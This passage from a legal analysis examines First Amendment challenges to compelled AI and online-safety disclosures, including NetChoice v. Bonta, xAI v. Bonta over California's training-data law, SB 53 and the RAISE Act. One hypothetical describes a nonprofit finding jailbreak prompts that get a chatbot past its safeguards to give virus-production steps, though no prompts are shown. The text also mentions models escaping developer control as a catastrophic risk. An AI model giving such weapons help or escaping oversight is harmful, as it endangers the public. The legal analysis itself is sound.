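Judge Milan Smith held that this requirement compelled speech because it made companies "opine on potential harm to children." California replied that a company could estimate children's exposure to harmful material without taking a position on what is harmful. Smith tested this argument against the state's own example, in which a student looks up eating disorders for a school project and is then shown more material about them. The company can't say whether this is a risk until it decides which material about eating disorders is harmful.

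Smith cited Kennedy's sentence, but only at the end of a list of authorities showing that forced disclosure, even of purely commercial information, leads to First Amendment review. The older cases on that list would have been enough to support the point. His answer to California's point that the reports were confidential is more striking. He wrote that the state had not explained why confidentiality would make the First Amendment irrelevant to a requirement to create the reports "in the first place." So a duty to create a document can violate the First Amendment even if the public never sees it. But the companies objected to writing down opinions, and the ruling does not give them a right to avoid taking measurements.

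The court applied strict scrutiny because the act required companies to take positions on controversial issues and to protect children from whatever material they had identified as harmful. Smith described the second requirement as turning companies into censors for the state. He refused to treat the reports as commercial speech because they weren't advertisements, they dealt with public controversies as well as the companies' products, and the companies had no clear economic reason to write them.

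The requirement then failed because California had less restrictive options, such as encouraging companies to offer content filters, educating parents and enforcing existing criminal laws. The reports' confidentiality did not change this result. Smith accepted that it might reduce the burden on companies, but pointed out that private reports do little to inform the public.

The reporting requirement is still blocked. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, decided in March 2026, the same three Ninth Circuit judges considered other parts of the act. They rejected NetChoice's facial challenge to the definition of which businesses the act covers, because NetChoice had not shown how the definition applied to services such as ride-hailing and payment apps. The judges said the reports were different because they raised the same First Amendment problem for every company that had to write one. An AI law that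 required every developer to answer the same question about risk could be challenged on its face in the same way.

According to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), the judges also kept the act's limits on using children's data and its ban on manipulative design on hold, but in this case because phrases such as "materially detrimental" were probably too vague. A duty to report "material risk" from an AI model could also be too vague if the legislature doesn't define the phrase.

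NetChoice is also challenging a similar reporting requirement in Maryland, arguing that the state is making companies "publicly condemn" themselves. In November 2025, Judge Richard Bennett of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland refused to dismiss the case, *NetChoice v. Brown*. He decided only that NetChoice had plausibly alleged a burden on protected speech, and left the level of review for later. The case was still pending in July 2026, when Bennett let NetChoice add a claim about interstate commerce, according to MLex's *NetChoice can add commerce clause claim in Maryland Kids Code challenge* (2026).

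### Reports that only an agency sees

The D.C. Circuit was much less troubled by a compulsory report in *Full Value Advisors, LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Brown, 2011). Investment managers with at least $100 million in certain securities must send the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a quarterly list of their holdings and their value, which the SEC normally publishes. Full Value, a hedge fund, feared that publication would drive up the price of shares it was still buying. It asked the SEC to keep its holdings confidential but refused to provide the details the agency needed to consider the request. It argued that having to disclose the information even to the agency alone was compelled speech.

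Judge Janice Rogers Brown disagreed because the SEC was the fund's only audience. She compared the filing to a tax return and wrote that Congress was regulating complex markets, not trying to suppress unpopular ideas. She found it sufficient that the demand was a rational way to decide which information deserved confidentiality. She did not rule on publication because the SEC might still have granted the fund's request. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on June 13, 2011 (Stride, 2011, *Fund's Disclosure Fight Falls Short In Supreme Court*), ten days before it decided *Sorrell*.

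*Sorrell* did little to weaken Brown's reasoning, since the SEC wasn't keeping information from anyone or favoring one side of a debate. The 2021 donor ruling weakened it more, because a government can no longer assume that a demand for information will get rational basis review just because only an agency will read the response. Smith relied on that ruling when he rejected California's argument about confidentiality.

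The decisions in *Full Value* and *NetChoice* are still compatible, because the first involved a factual list of shares and prices and the second involved opinions about which content harms children. The distinction isn't perfectly clean, since a fund that wanted confidentiality also had to describe its investment strategy and explain why disclosure would hurt it, which requires some judgment. But the fund was explaining its own business to get a benefit it had requested, and it didn't have to take a position on a public controversy.

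A developer's choice of court could therefore matter. Smith's opinion binds federal trial judges in California, where many AI companies are based. A developer that challenged a federal reporting rule in Washington would have to address Brown's opinion.

### From harmful content to weapons

Goldman (2024), a law professor who had filed a brief in the case, predicted in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code* that the 2024 ruling would help invalidate many attempts to regulate the internet and AI. He also said it cast doubt on laws requiring risk assessments generally.

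The opinion is narrower. Smith wrote that making businesses measure certain risks and disclose them to the government "might not create a problem." He objected to California's requirement because the risk to be measured was that children would see "disfavored speech." He also left open whether the state could require a shorter report on features that keep children online or on the collection of sensitive data.

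Smith pointed to California's general privacy law to show that other laws were safe. That law requires some large companies to disclose figures such as how many people asked them to delete their data. The comparison was too easy, because the same law also calls for regular risk assessments, which resemble the blocked reports more than a count of deletion requests does.

Most of the court's concerns don't apply to a virus test. The scores of 41 and 33 describe how people performed with the developer's own product. The developer doesn't have to evaluate what other people post online, and whether to help amateurs grow dangerous viruses is not a matter of political dispute.

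The judgment about "material risk" is harder to defend. Experts may disagree about whether eight points on a written test would matter in a laboratory, where people also need equipment and practical skill. The Ninth Circuit has sometimes treated scientific disagreement as controversy. As Sokhansanj and Arnold explain, the court upheld a city's required notice about cell phone radiation in 2019 but later ruled against cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate and for acrylamide, because scientists disputed the risk. Those rulings concerned warnings to consumers, not reports to an agency, but a developer could cite them to argue that a compelled statement about weapons risk is also controversial.

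A duty to reduce the risk would strengthen the resemblance to *NetChoice*. A chatbot helps someone make a virus mainly by giving them information, so the developer would have to decide which answers are too dangerous and stop the model from giving them. The developer would call this censorship on the state's behalf. The state could reply that detailed help with a weapon is far easier to identify than "potentially harmful" content, and that the duty doesn't cover general discussion of viruses. That reply would be convincing only if the statute's text limited the duty to detailed help with weapons.

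Smith's opinion also doesn't settle which level of review applies to a confidential report of test scores. Such a report isn't an advertisement, and a developer may have no economic reason to write it, so it might not count as commercial speech. The Zauderer test would then not apply, even though the scores are purely factual. But the court's two reasons for strict scrutiny would also be absent. A judge might apply exacting scrutiny, as in the donor case, or follow *Full Value* and ask only whether the demand is rational. The state should be able to satisfy either standard by showing that officials will use the scores, for example to decide which models need closer inspection.

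Legislators can reduce the risk by having agency scientists, rather than the developer, decide whether the model poses a material risk. The developer could report the scores, the test questions and the method, and the agency would then be expressing its own opinion. But scores without interpretation can mislead, since a developer that barely tries to get dangerous answers out of its model will report a low number. A state could specify the method in detail to prevent this, but the method might soon be out of date.

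An outside auditor could make the judgment instead. According to Akerman, the version of Illinois's SB 315 that was awaiting the governor's signature required independent third parties to check every year whether developers were following their own safety protocols. An auditor that chooses this work has a weaker compelled-speech claim, and the developer doesn't have to endorse the auditor's conclusions. The developer would still have to hand over records, but that is closer to the demand in *Full Value*.

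California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, was legally riskier. It would have let developers certify that they had "reasonably exclud[ed] the possibility" that a model had extremely hazardous capabilities, such as enabling biological weapons that could cause mass casualties. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that courts should uphold laws like this. The certificate would have been an opinion about risk, which makes it vulnerable under *NetChoice*. But a developer that couldn't sign it could still have complied by taking precautions against misuse.

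### A ban on publishing test results

Bans on publishing test results resemble the law struck down in *Sorrell* much more than testing duties do. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of the legal risks facing AI regulation, advises lawmakers to plan for First Amendment challenges if they restrict AI research itself. A restriction on publishing research would be among the easiest to challenge.

Suppose a nonprofit tests a popular chatbot and finds 12 prompts that bypass its safeguards and make it give accurate instructions for one step in producing a virus. The nonprofit wants to publish the prompts, the answers and a summary saying that the model is unsafe. A state law forbids publishing test results showing that an AI model can help produce a listed virus.

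The nonprofit's argument doesn't depend on the disputed word "creation," because the nonprofit already has the information and wants to pass it on. It can rely on *Bartnicki* and on what the Supreme Court said in *Sorrell* about information in private hands. Whether the state's law applies depends on what the results show, so the law would ordinarily face strict scrutiny.

The law would also have let the developer advertise that its chatbot refused every request, had it done so, but it bars critics from publishing evidence that the chatbot failed. This gives the nonprofit a good argument that the state is discriminating by viewpoint, as Vermont did.

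If the law had required the developer to run the tests itself, the state might argue instead that the results exist only because of its law and are therefore a kind of government record. Vermont made much the same argument about pharmacy records and lost because the records were in private hands. Requiring a company to run tests doesn't give the state control over what the company says about the results.

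The government's best justification for secrecy is that some results are themselves dangerous. Anyone who reads the 12 prompts can use them, and the chatbot's answers may be useful even without the chatbot. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, because the possible harm was so great. The case is only a modest precedent because the government dropped it after similar information appeared elsewhere, before an appeals court had ruled on the judge's order.

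This justification supports a ban on publishing the prompts and answers, but not a ban on saying that the model failed. That statement is important to customers and voters, and it gives an attacker little help beyond showing that an attack might be worth trying. Banning it would mostly protect the developer's reputation. The state would have a better chance with a law that covered only usable instructions and working prompts, applied whether or not the results embarrassed the developer, and let the nonprofit publish the prompts once the developer had fixed the flaw. That time limit makes less sense for a model whose weights are public, because people who have already downloaded it can keep using the flawed version.

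Congress could defend such a law more easily than a state could, because the Court deferred to the federal government in *Humanitarian Law Project*. Even Congress would have trouble defending it if the same instructions were already in a published textbook, since the ban would then keep little from an attacker.

How the nonprofit got its information could change the answer. If it used the public chatbot, the state has no special claim to control what the nonprofit learned. But if the law had made the developer give the nonprofit access to an unreleased model on condition that it keep certain details secret, the state could rely on *Seattle Times Co. v. Rhinehart* (1984), which Kennedy discussed in *Sorrell*. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld an order barring a newspaper from publishing information it had obtained only through court-ordered disclosure by its opponent in a lawsuit. The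 newspaper could still publish the same facts if it got them another way, and a secrecy rule for testers should allow them to do the same.

Developers can also require outside testers to sign nondisclosure agreements. The First Amendment restrains governments, so it doesn't stop a private company from requiring one.

### Access only for approved purposes

A legislature might let some people see dangerous test results instead of banning disclosure completely. Suppose it lets developers share full results with anyone who will use them for "safety research or public education," but not for "marketing or political advocacy." A university could get the results to design better safeguards, but a group campaigning for a ban on large models could not, nor could a competitor that wanted to advertise its own chatbot as safer.

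This law has almost the same structure as Vermont's, because both make access to privately held information depend on what the recipient plans to say. It is harder to defend than Vermont's because it excludes political advocacy, and political speech gets more protection than advertising. A court would very likely apply strict scrutiny.

The government would say that it is limiting how many people have dangerous details. That is a serious interest, but the approved purposes don't serve it well. Wanting to change the law doesn't make a campaign group more likely to build a weapon, and the group might store the results safely, while a university laboratory with poor computer security could leak them.

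The legislature could instead require every recipient to pass a background check, store the results on a secure system and keep the working prompts confidential. The campaign group could then use the results to argue that the model is too dangerous to sell, and the developer could use them to argue that it isn't. This would be close to the "more coherent policy" that Kennedy recommended to Vermont, because the restrictions would depend on the danger rather than the recipient's message. The confidentiality rule would still restrict speech, so the government would need evidence that the prompts are dangerous.

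The government has more freedom if an agency holds the results. In *United Reporting*, California released arrestees' addresses for purposes such as journalism and scholarship, but not for selling products. The Supreme Court rejected a facial challenge but did not decide whether the purpose limit was constitutional. An agency that released test results to friendly researchers and withheld them from critics could therefore still face an as-applied challenge. Withholding the agency's copy also would not give the government any power to stop a developer from publishing its own.

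## Duties to publish training data summaries and safety documents

A law that requires an AI developer to publish a document compels the developer to speak, so the First Amendment applies on almost any theory. A developer challenging the law doesn't need to rely on Kennedy's statement that creating information is speech. The main disputes are over how strictly a judge should review such a law and whether the state can justify it.

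The leading case, *xAI v. Bonta*, concerns a California law on training data. The appeals court's reasoning could also affect California's and New York's laws on safety documents.

### What AB 2013 requires

California's Assembly Bill 2013 became law in September 2024 and took effect on January 1, 2026. A developer that offers a generative AI system to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets it used to develop the system. The summary must cover twelve topics, which Judge Jesus Bernal lists in the ruling excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*:

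1. who owns the datasets or where they came from
2. how they further the system's intended purpose
3. how many data points they contain, which may be a range
4. what types of data points they contain
5. whether any of the data is under copyright, trademark or patent
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
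9. whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why
10. when the data was collected, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data, which software generates

A developer could cover several topics in one sentence, for example by writing that it gathered 10 to 15 trillion words from public web pages and licensed news archives between 2019 and 2025 and removed duplicates to improve accuracy. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained Grok on her drawings. She might learn a dataset's source and when the developer collected it, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

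Most of the topics require only facts, but topics 2 and 9 also require reasons. xAI focused on those two in its appeal, according to a brief by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST, 2026), a nonprofit that supports California. LASST replies that developers' reasons for cleaning data are uncontroversial. That is true of removing duplicates, but less true of removing posts a developer considers hateful, because explaining why would reveal its views about what counts as hateful.

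### xAI's arguments

xAI sued on December 29, 2025. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop California from enforcing the law against it while the case continues. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) makes two arguments that have little to do with *Sorrell*. The first is that California is taking xAI's trade secrets without paying for them. If a developer trains a legal model on an unusual source and has to name it, competitors can start using the same source. The second is that the law is too vague, since a developer can't tell whether a "high-level" summary should be 100 words or 100 pages.

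The free speech argument relies on cases about compelled speech. In *Hurley*, the parade case, the Supreme Court said that the right not to speak covers facts as well as opinions. In *Riley* (1988), it struck down a rule that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached charities. xAI argues that AB 2013 is likewise content-based because it dictates what a developer must discuss.

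xAI also accuses California of viewpoint discrimination. The law exempts systems used only for security or for operating aircraft, and systems developed for national security. xAI calls these purposes "proxies" for viewpoint, since a developer of creative-writing models must disclose its data and a developer of flight software need not. This is a weak argument. Flight software doesn't express an opposing view, and a more natural explanation for the exemption is that ordinary consumers don't shop for it.

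xAI's better argument is that the law would fail even intermediate scrutiny because the summaries are of little use to consumers. People care about how well a model works, xAI says, and its published "model cards" already report test results, including tests for political bias. Competitors, on the other hand, would know exactly what to do with details about its data.

The practical dispute is fairly narrow. xAI posted a limited summary two days before California's law took effect, and it worries that the state will demand more. Its First Amendment challenge is only to the law as applied to xAI, although other developers could cite a win.

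### One citation to Sorrell

xAI's motion cites *Sorrell* once, and not for the statement that information is speech. It quotes a passage on page 565, where Kennedy concluded from the Vermont legislature's "expressed statement of purpose" that the state was targeting a viewpoint. xAI inserts AB 2013 into the quotation in place of Vermont's law. But twelve pages earlier, the same motion acknowledges that AB 2013 "lacks a statement of purpose."

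To fill that gap, xAI relies on a state senate analysis that says the law will help "identify and mitigate biases." The full sentence, which LASST quotes, also mentions false answers, privacy and copyright. xAI also quotes a harsher phrase about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases," but Judge Bernal pointed out that it came from the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill. A supporter's argument is much weaker evidence of a legislature's purpose than the findings Vermont's legislators wrote into their act.

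The two sides also mean different things by bias. LASST's example is a traffic model trained only on weekday commutes, which will predict weekend traffic poorly. xAI takes the word to mean its editorial outlook. A summary of training data could reveal either kind of bias, so the word alone does not show that California wanted to change what chatbots say about politics.

California doesn't dispute that the First Amendment covers the training data summary it requires, so Kennedy's statement that information is speech would have added nothing here. The state told the appeals court that the summary is "classic commercial speech," according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), and commercial speech gets First Amendment protection.

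*Sorrell*'s reference to the "creation" of information might have supported one of xAI's complaints. The company says it would have to locate, catalog and summarize information about its datasets, so the law makes it produce a record as well as publish one. But xAI presents this work as a cost, not as a separate burden on speech. The published excerpts from Bernal's ruling don't mention *Sorrell*, and LASST cites only Breyer's dissent in the case, for the point that privacy is an important state interest.

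### Judge Bernal's ruling

Bernal, a federal trial judge in the Central District of California, denied the injunction on March 4, 2026. He first decided that AB 2013 probably compels only commercial speech. A training data summary gives people information they can use to choose between AI models, even though it does not propose a sale. A buyer who plans to ask a model medical questions might want to know whether its developer trained it on medical data.

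He then rejected the claim that California was trying to influence Grok's answers, because nothing in the statute regulates or censors a model based on its data. He accepted that some people might use the summaries to avoid models they consider politically biased, but thought consumers are entitled to do that.

Bernal then had to choose between the two tests for commercial speech. He wrote that he might be inclined to find the disclosures factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, which would satisfy the Zauderer test. But the Supreme Court has rarely used that test outside cases about misleading advertising, so he applied the stricter Central Hudson test. He described xAI as the party asking for Zauderer review, but xAI's motion never cites *Zauderer* and asks for strict scrutiny, so he may have meant California.

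Applying the Central Hudson test, Bernal found it hard to believe that no consumer could use the summaries. But he thought evidence might eventually show that they have little value or that California had required more than it needed. He concluded that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing" but not the likelihood required for an injunction. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals."

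The last step is the weakest part of the ruling. Under the Central Hudson test, the state must justify its law, yet Bernal treated the lack of evidence as a point against xAI. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), about a federal law on online pornography, the Supreme Court upheld a preliminary injunction because the government would have the burden of proof at trial and had not shown that the challengers' alternatives would be less effective. xAI can argue that California, too, should have had to show why model cards are not enough.

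Bernal also rejected the vagueness claim for now. He noted that the statute follows the phrase "high-level summary" with a precise list, and that xAI had no trouble using the word "dataset" throughout its complaint, though it claimed the word was unclear.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026, and had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI. The judges are reviewing only Bernal's refusal to grant an injunction. They could affirm it by finding that xAI has not yet proved enough, without deciding the larger questions.

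### X Corp. and Stolfi

Two recent Ninth Circuit decisions point in different directions. One of them, *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), concerned a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderate categories such as hate speech, racism and misinformation. A trial judge had upheld the law under the Zauderer test, but the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and ordered the reporting provisions blocked. As LASST explains, the court accepted that existing terms of service may be commercial speech. But the law made companies restate their practices in the state's terms, and so reveal their opinions on heated political topics.

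In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (Koh, 2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that requires drug manufacturers to report information about certain drugs to a state agency and explain how they set their prices. The agency usually posts the reports online, but it must withhold trade secrets unless disclosure is in the public interest. Judge Lucy Koh treated the reports as commercial speech, although they don't propose a sale, and applied the Central Hudson test. Healthcare Innovation's *Oregon Drug Pricing Transparency Law Remains In Effect* quotes her as finding a substantial state interest in helping buyers, who know much less about the market than manufacturers do.

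Judge Carlos Bea dissented in part. According to the court's summary, reprinted in an appendix filed by the manufacturers' trade group, PhRMA (2026), he thought that explaining a pricing strategy was not commercial speech and that requiring it failed strict scrutiny.

AB 2013 is closer to the Oregon law than to the one in *X Corp.* because it doesn't require developers to say what they think about racism or misinformation. Most of the topics it covers are also more plainly factual than the reasons for a drug's price. xAI told the Ninth Circuit that *Stolfi* is different because Oregon manufacturers report to an agency, while AB 2013 makes developers publish the information themselves. The difference is small, since the Oregon agency posts most of what it receives.

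xAI could make more of one word. Koh described the drug reports as "product-specific economic information." When LASST quotes this description to defend AB 2013, it replaces "economic" with an ellipsis. The omission matters because a price is obviously part of a transaction, while the source of a model's training data is a fact about how someone made the product. LASST's comparison with ingredient labels is a good answer, and at the February hearing xAI's own lawyers compared training data to ingredients when they argued that it was a trade secret. But the Ninth Circuit would have to extend *Stolfi* slightly to uphold AB 2013 on the same reasoning.

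xAI also shortened a quotation to its advantage. It says the Supreme Court has "defined" commercial speech as speech that only proposes a transaction. LASST points out that the Court actually wrote "usually defined."

The Supreme Court may settle the question first. PhRMA asked it to review *Stolfi*, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*, and in June 2026 the Court asked the federal government for its views. Morgan estimates in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* (2026) that the justices do this for about a dozen of the thousands of petitions they receive each term. If the Court narrows the definition of commercial speech, Bernal's main reason for avoiding strict scrutiny could disappear.

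California's climate disclosure laws raise the same issue. In November 2025, the Ninth Circuit temporarily blocked SB 261, which requires companies to report their financial risks from climate change, but not SB 253, which requires them to report emissions data, according to King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California’s SB 253 and SB 261* (2026). The split fits a distinction between judgments and facts, although a temporary order is weak evidence of how a court will finally rule. At oral argument in January 2026, the judges focused on whether the reports were commercial speech, according to Pillsbury's *Ninth Circuit Oral Argument Highlights*.

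### Central Hudson or Zauderer

LASST argues that Bernal should have used the Zauderer test. In the 2019 case about cell phone radiation, the Ninth Circuit held that the test applies to compelled commercial disclosures even when the state is not trying to prevent deception. Bernal had to follow that decision unless the Supreme Court had overruled it, and the Supreme Court does not overrule a lower court's use of a test by declining to extend the test itself. LASST also says that xAI has dropped its argument that the disclosures are controversial or not factual. If so, the Zauderer test is the better choice under the Ninth Circuit's current precedents.

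xAI thinks neither test should apply. Its position is clearest in a Supreme Court brief supporting PhRMA, xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026). The company argues that courts review limits on commercial speech leniently because the speaker is already trying to sell something. A state may then require an advertiser to add a fact that keeps the advertisement from misleading people. But when a company has said nothing, the state is simply forcing it to speak.

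The problem with this argument is that xAI already speaks publicly about Grok by promoting it and publishing test results. AB 2013 requires developers to post the summary on their own websites. Although xAI can fairly say that it has kept quiet about its training data, courts do not usually treat a nutrition label as a serious threat to free speech, even if the food company would prefer not to disclose saturated fat.

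The choice of test could affect whether individual topics survive. Topic 11, for example, covers the date when a developer first used each dataset. Under the Zauderer test, California could probably defend it by saying that the dates help users judge how current a model is. Under the Central Hudson test, a judge could ask why the collection dates in topic 10 don't already do that. The law as a whole would probably survive either test, but California would need better evidence under Central Hudson.

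California could get some of that evidence from business customers, who are more likely than casual users to understand the summaries. LASST notes that hospitals must protect patient privacy and that companies worry about copyright claims when they use AI. Its claims about public health are less convincing. It suggests the summaries could show whether a developer trained a model on data linked to suicidal thoughts, but none of the twelve topics covers that.

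### The free flow of information

The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which usually argues for strong free speech protection, filed a brief supporting California. The Institute argues that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that help accurate information about commercial products reach the public, because AI companies otherwise control what anyone can learn about their systems (Knight First Amendment Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

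This argument uses one of *Sorrell*'s main values against a company. Vermont's law kept truthful information from people who could use it, while California's law gives the public more information. If commercial speech is protected in order to inform its audience, requiring a factual summary serves that purpose.

xAI had attacked this reasoning in its Supreme Court brief four months earlier, calling it circular. Almost any fact about a product might interest a buyer, so almost any required disclosure would count as commercial speech. The same interest would then justify the requirement. Shoppers might like to know how Hermès decides who gets to buy a Birkin bag, or how many hours junior bankers at Goldman Sachs work. On xAI's account, a state could force both companies to answer.

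xAI has a good objection to a rule that lets a state require companies to disclose anything consumers would like to know. Courts already say that "consumer curiosity" alone is not enough to justify a disclosure requirement, but xAI replies that nobody can distinguish curiosity from a useful interest in information. A workable test is whether the state can identify a decision that the fact would help someone make. A clinic choosing a model has a practical reason to ask whether the developer trained it on medical data, while it is harder to think of such a reason for most people who are curious about Birkin bags.

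xAI also argues that the right to stay silent deserves as much protection as the right to speak, and quotes *Riley* for support. But the quoted passage is about "fully protected expression," so it does not answer the claim that a training data summary is commercial speech and gets less protection.

In its Colorado case, xAI relies on the public's right to receive information from Grok, so it wants judges to give considerable weight to users' interest in information. In its California case, it wants them to give that interest very little weight. The two positions don't contradict each other, because a right to hear willing speakers doesn't oblige anyone to speak.

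### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require safety documents instead of training data summaries. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The table compares SB 53 with the amended RAISE Act.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same |
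| Developers with the most duties | More than $500 million in revenue the year before | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Generally 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

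Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. The statute defines these as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Examples include a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The framework must also cover how the developer protects model weights from theft and who inside the company is responsible for following the framework.

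A developer that releases a new covered model must publish a report with basic details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They send the state's emergency services office separate summaries of the risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months.

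The RAISE Act requires large developers to publish similar frameworks and model reports, and creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Both acts let companies redact trade secrets from what they publish. Because AB 2013 does not, xAI's complaint about lost property is stronger against that law than it would be against these two.

xAI's California lawsuit does not challenge either act. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, published in July 2026, describes its appeal as a threat to both, and to Illinois's SB 315, but mentions no lawsuit aimed at them directly. The people it interviewed, who all support California, thought xAI would probably lose. They were more worried about a ruling that applies strict scrutiny to compelled disclosures generally.

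### Facts and judgments in safety documents

The different duties in SB 53 could face different levels of review. These are predictions, based mainly on the Ninth Circuit's decisions.

| Duty | What the developer must provide | Likely review |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model report | Facts about the product | Zauderer test |
| Published framework | Its policies, including how it judges risk | Central Hudson test, possibly Zauderer |
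| Published risk summary | Its conclusions about its own model | Central Hudson test or strict scrutiny |
| Internal-use summary for the state | Its conclusions, sent to officials | Exacting scrutiny |
| Incident report for the state | Mostly facts about what happened | Exacting scrutiny or rational basis review |

The basic model report should be easy to defend. Release dates, supported languages and the developer's stated intended uses for the model are all facts, and users have obvious reasons to want them.

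The framework that SB 53 requires is harder to classify. When a company describes a policy it already has, the description is factual even if the policy rests on opinions. *X Corp.* helps California because the court suggested that a state could require companies to publish existing policies. But SB 53 also requires developers to cover certain subjects and defines catastrophic risk for them. A developer that considers these dangers far-fetched could argue that the state is forcing it to discuss them in the state's terms.

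California's best defense of SB 53 is that the law does not require developers to reach a particular conclusion. A developer can set its own thresholds and explain why it thinks a danger is remote. The developer must follow what it publishes, but that requirement regulates conduct, much as enforcing a contract does.

The duty to publish a risk summary is the most vulnerable because a developer has to state what it concluded about its model. It resembles California's blocked requirement for reports on harm to children, although it doesn't make the developer judge other people's posts. A risk summary can also make a model look dangerous, and Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be more skeptical of required disclosures that do this than of ones that explain how a product works.

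The summary is also harder to describe as commercial speech than AB 2013's training data disclosures are. It matters greatly to the public that a model gave dangerous help with a virus, but knowing this rarely helps someone choose software for writing emails. If a judge concludes that the summary has little to do with any transaction, strict scrutiny applies by default.

California could respond by citing *NIFLA* (2018), where the Supreme Court said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings. xAI concedes in a footnote that such warnings may qualify for *Zauderer* review. A risk summary resembles a warning in purpose, though it is much longer and the developer writes it. In criticizing AB 2013, xAI also argued in its motion that reports by people who test models are more useful than lists of training data, so it would be awkward for xAI to call SB 53's test results useless.

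If strict scrutiny applied, California could easily show a compelling interest in preventing mass deaths. A challenger would argue that confidential reports to an agency would serve that interest with less compelled public speech. California would need evidence that publication adds something, such as outside researchers finding mistakes that officials had missed. Without that evidence, the state might lose the requirement to publish a summary, but it could require a confidential report instead.

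The duty to file documents that only officials see would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. An incident report mainly covers what happened and when, although the developer must also explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. The internal-use summaries contain more judgment, so the outcome for them may depend on whether the state can show that it uses them.

New York might have an easier time defending the RAISE Act in court. Appeals from its federal trial courts go to the Second Circuit, which in 2001 applied the Zauderer test to Vermont's required labels on products containing mercury, even though Vermont was not trying to correct misleading advertising. That decision helps most with the RAISE Act's factual reports, because the label stated a fact, that a lamp contained mercury. It helps less with estimates of catastrophic risk, which Vermont did not require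 from lamp manufacturers.
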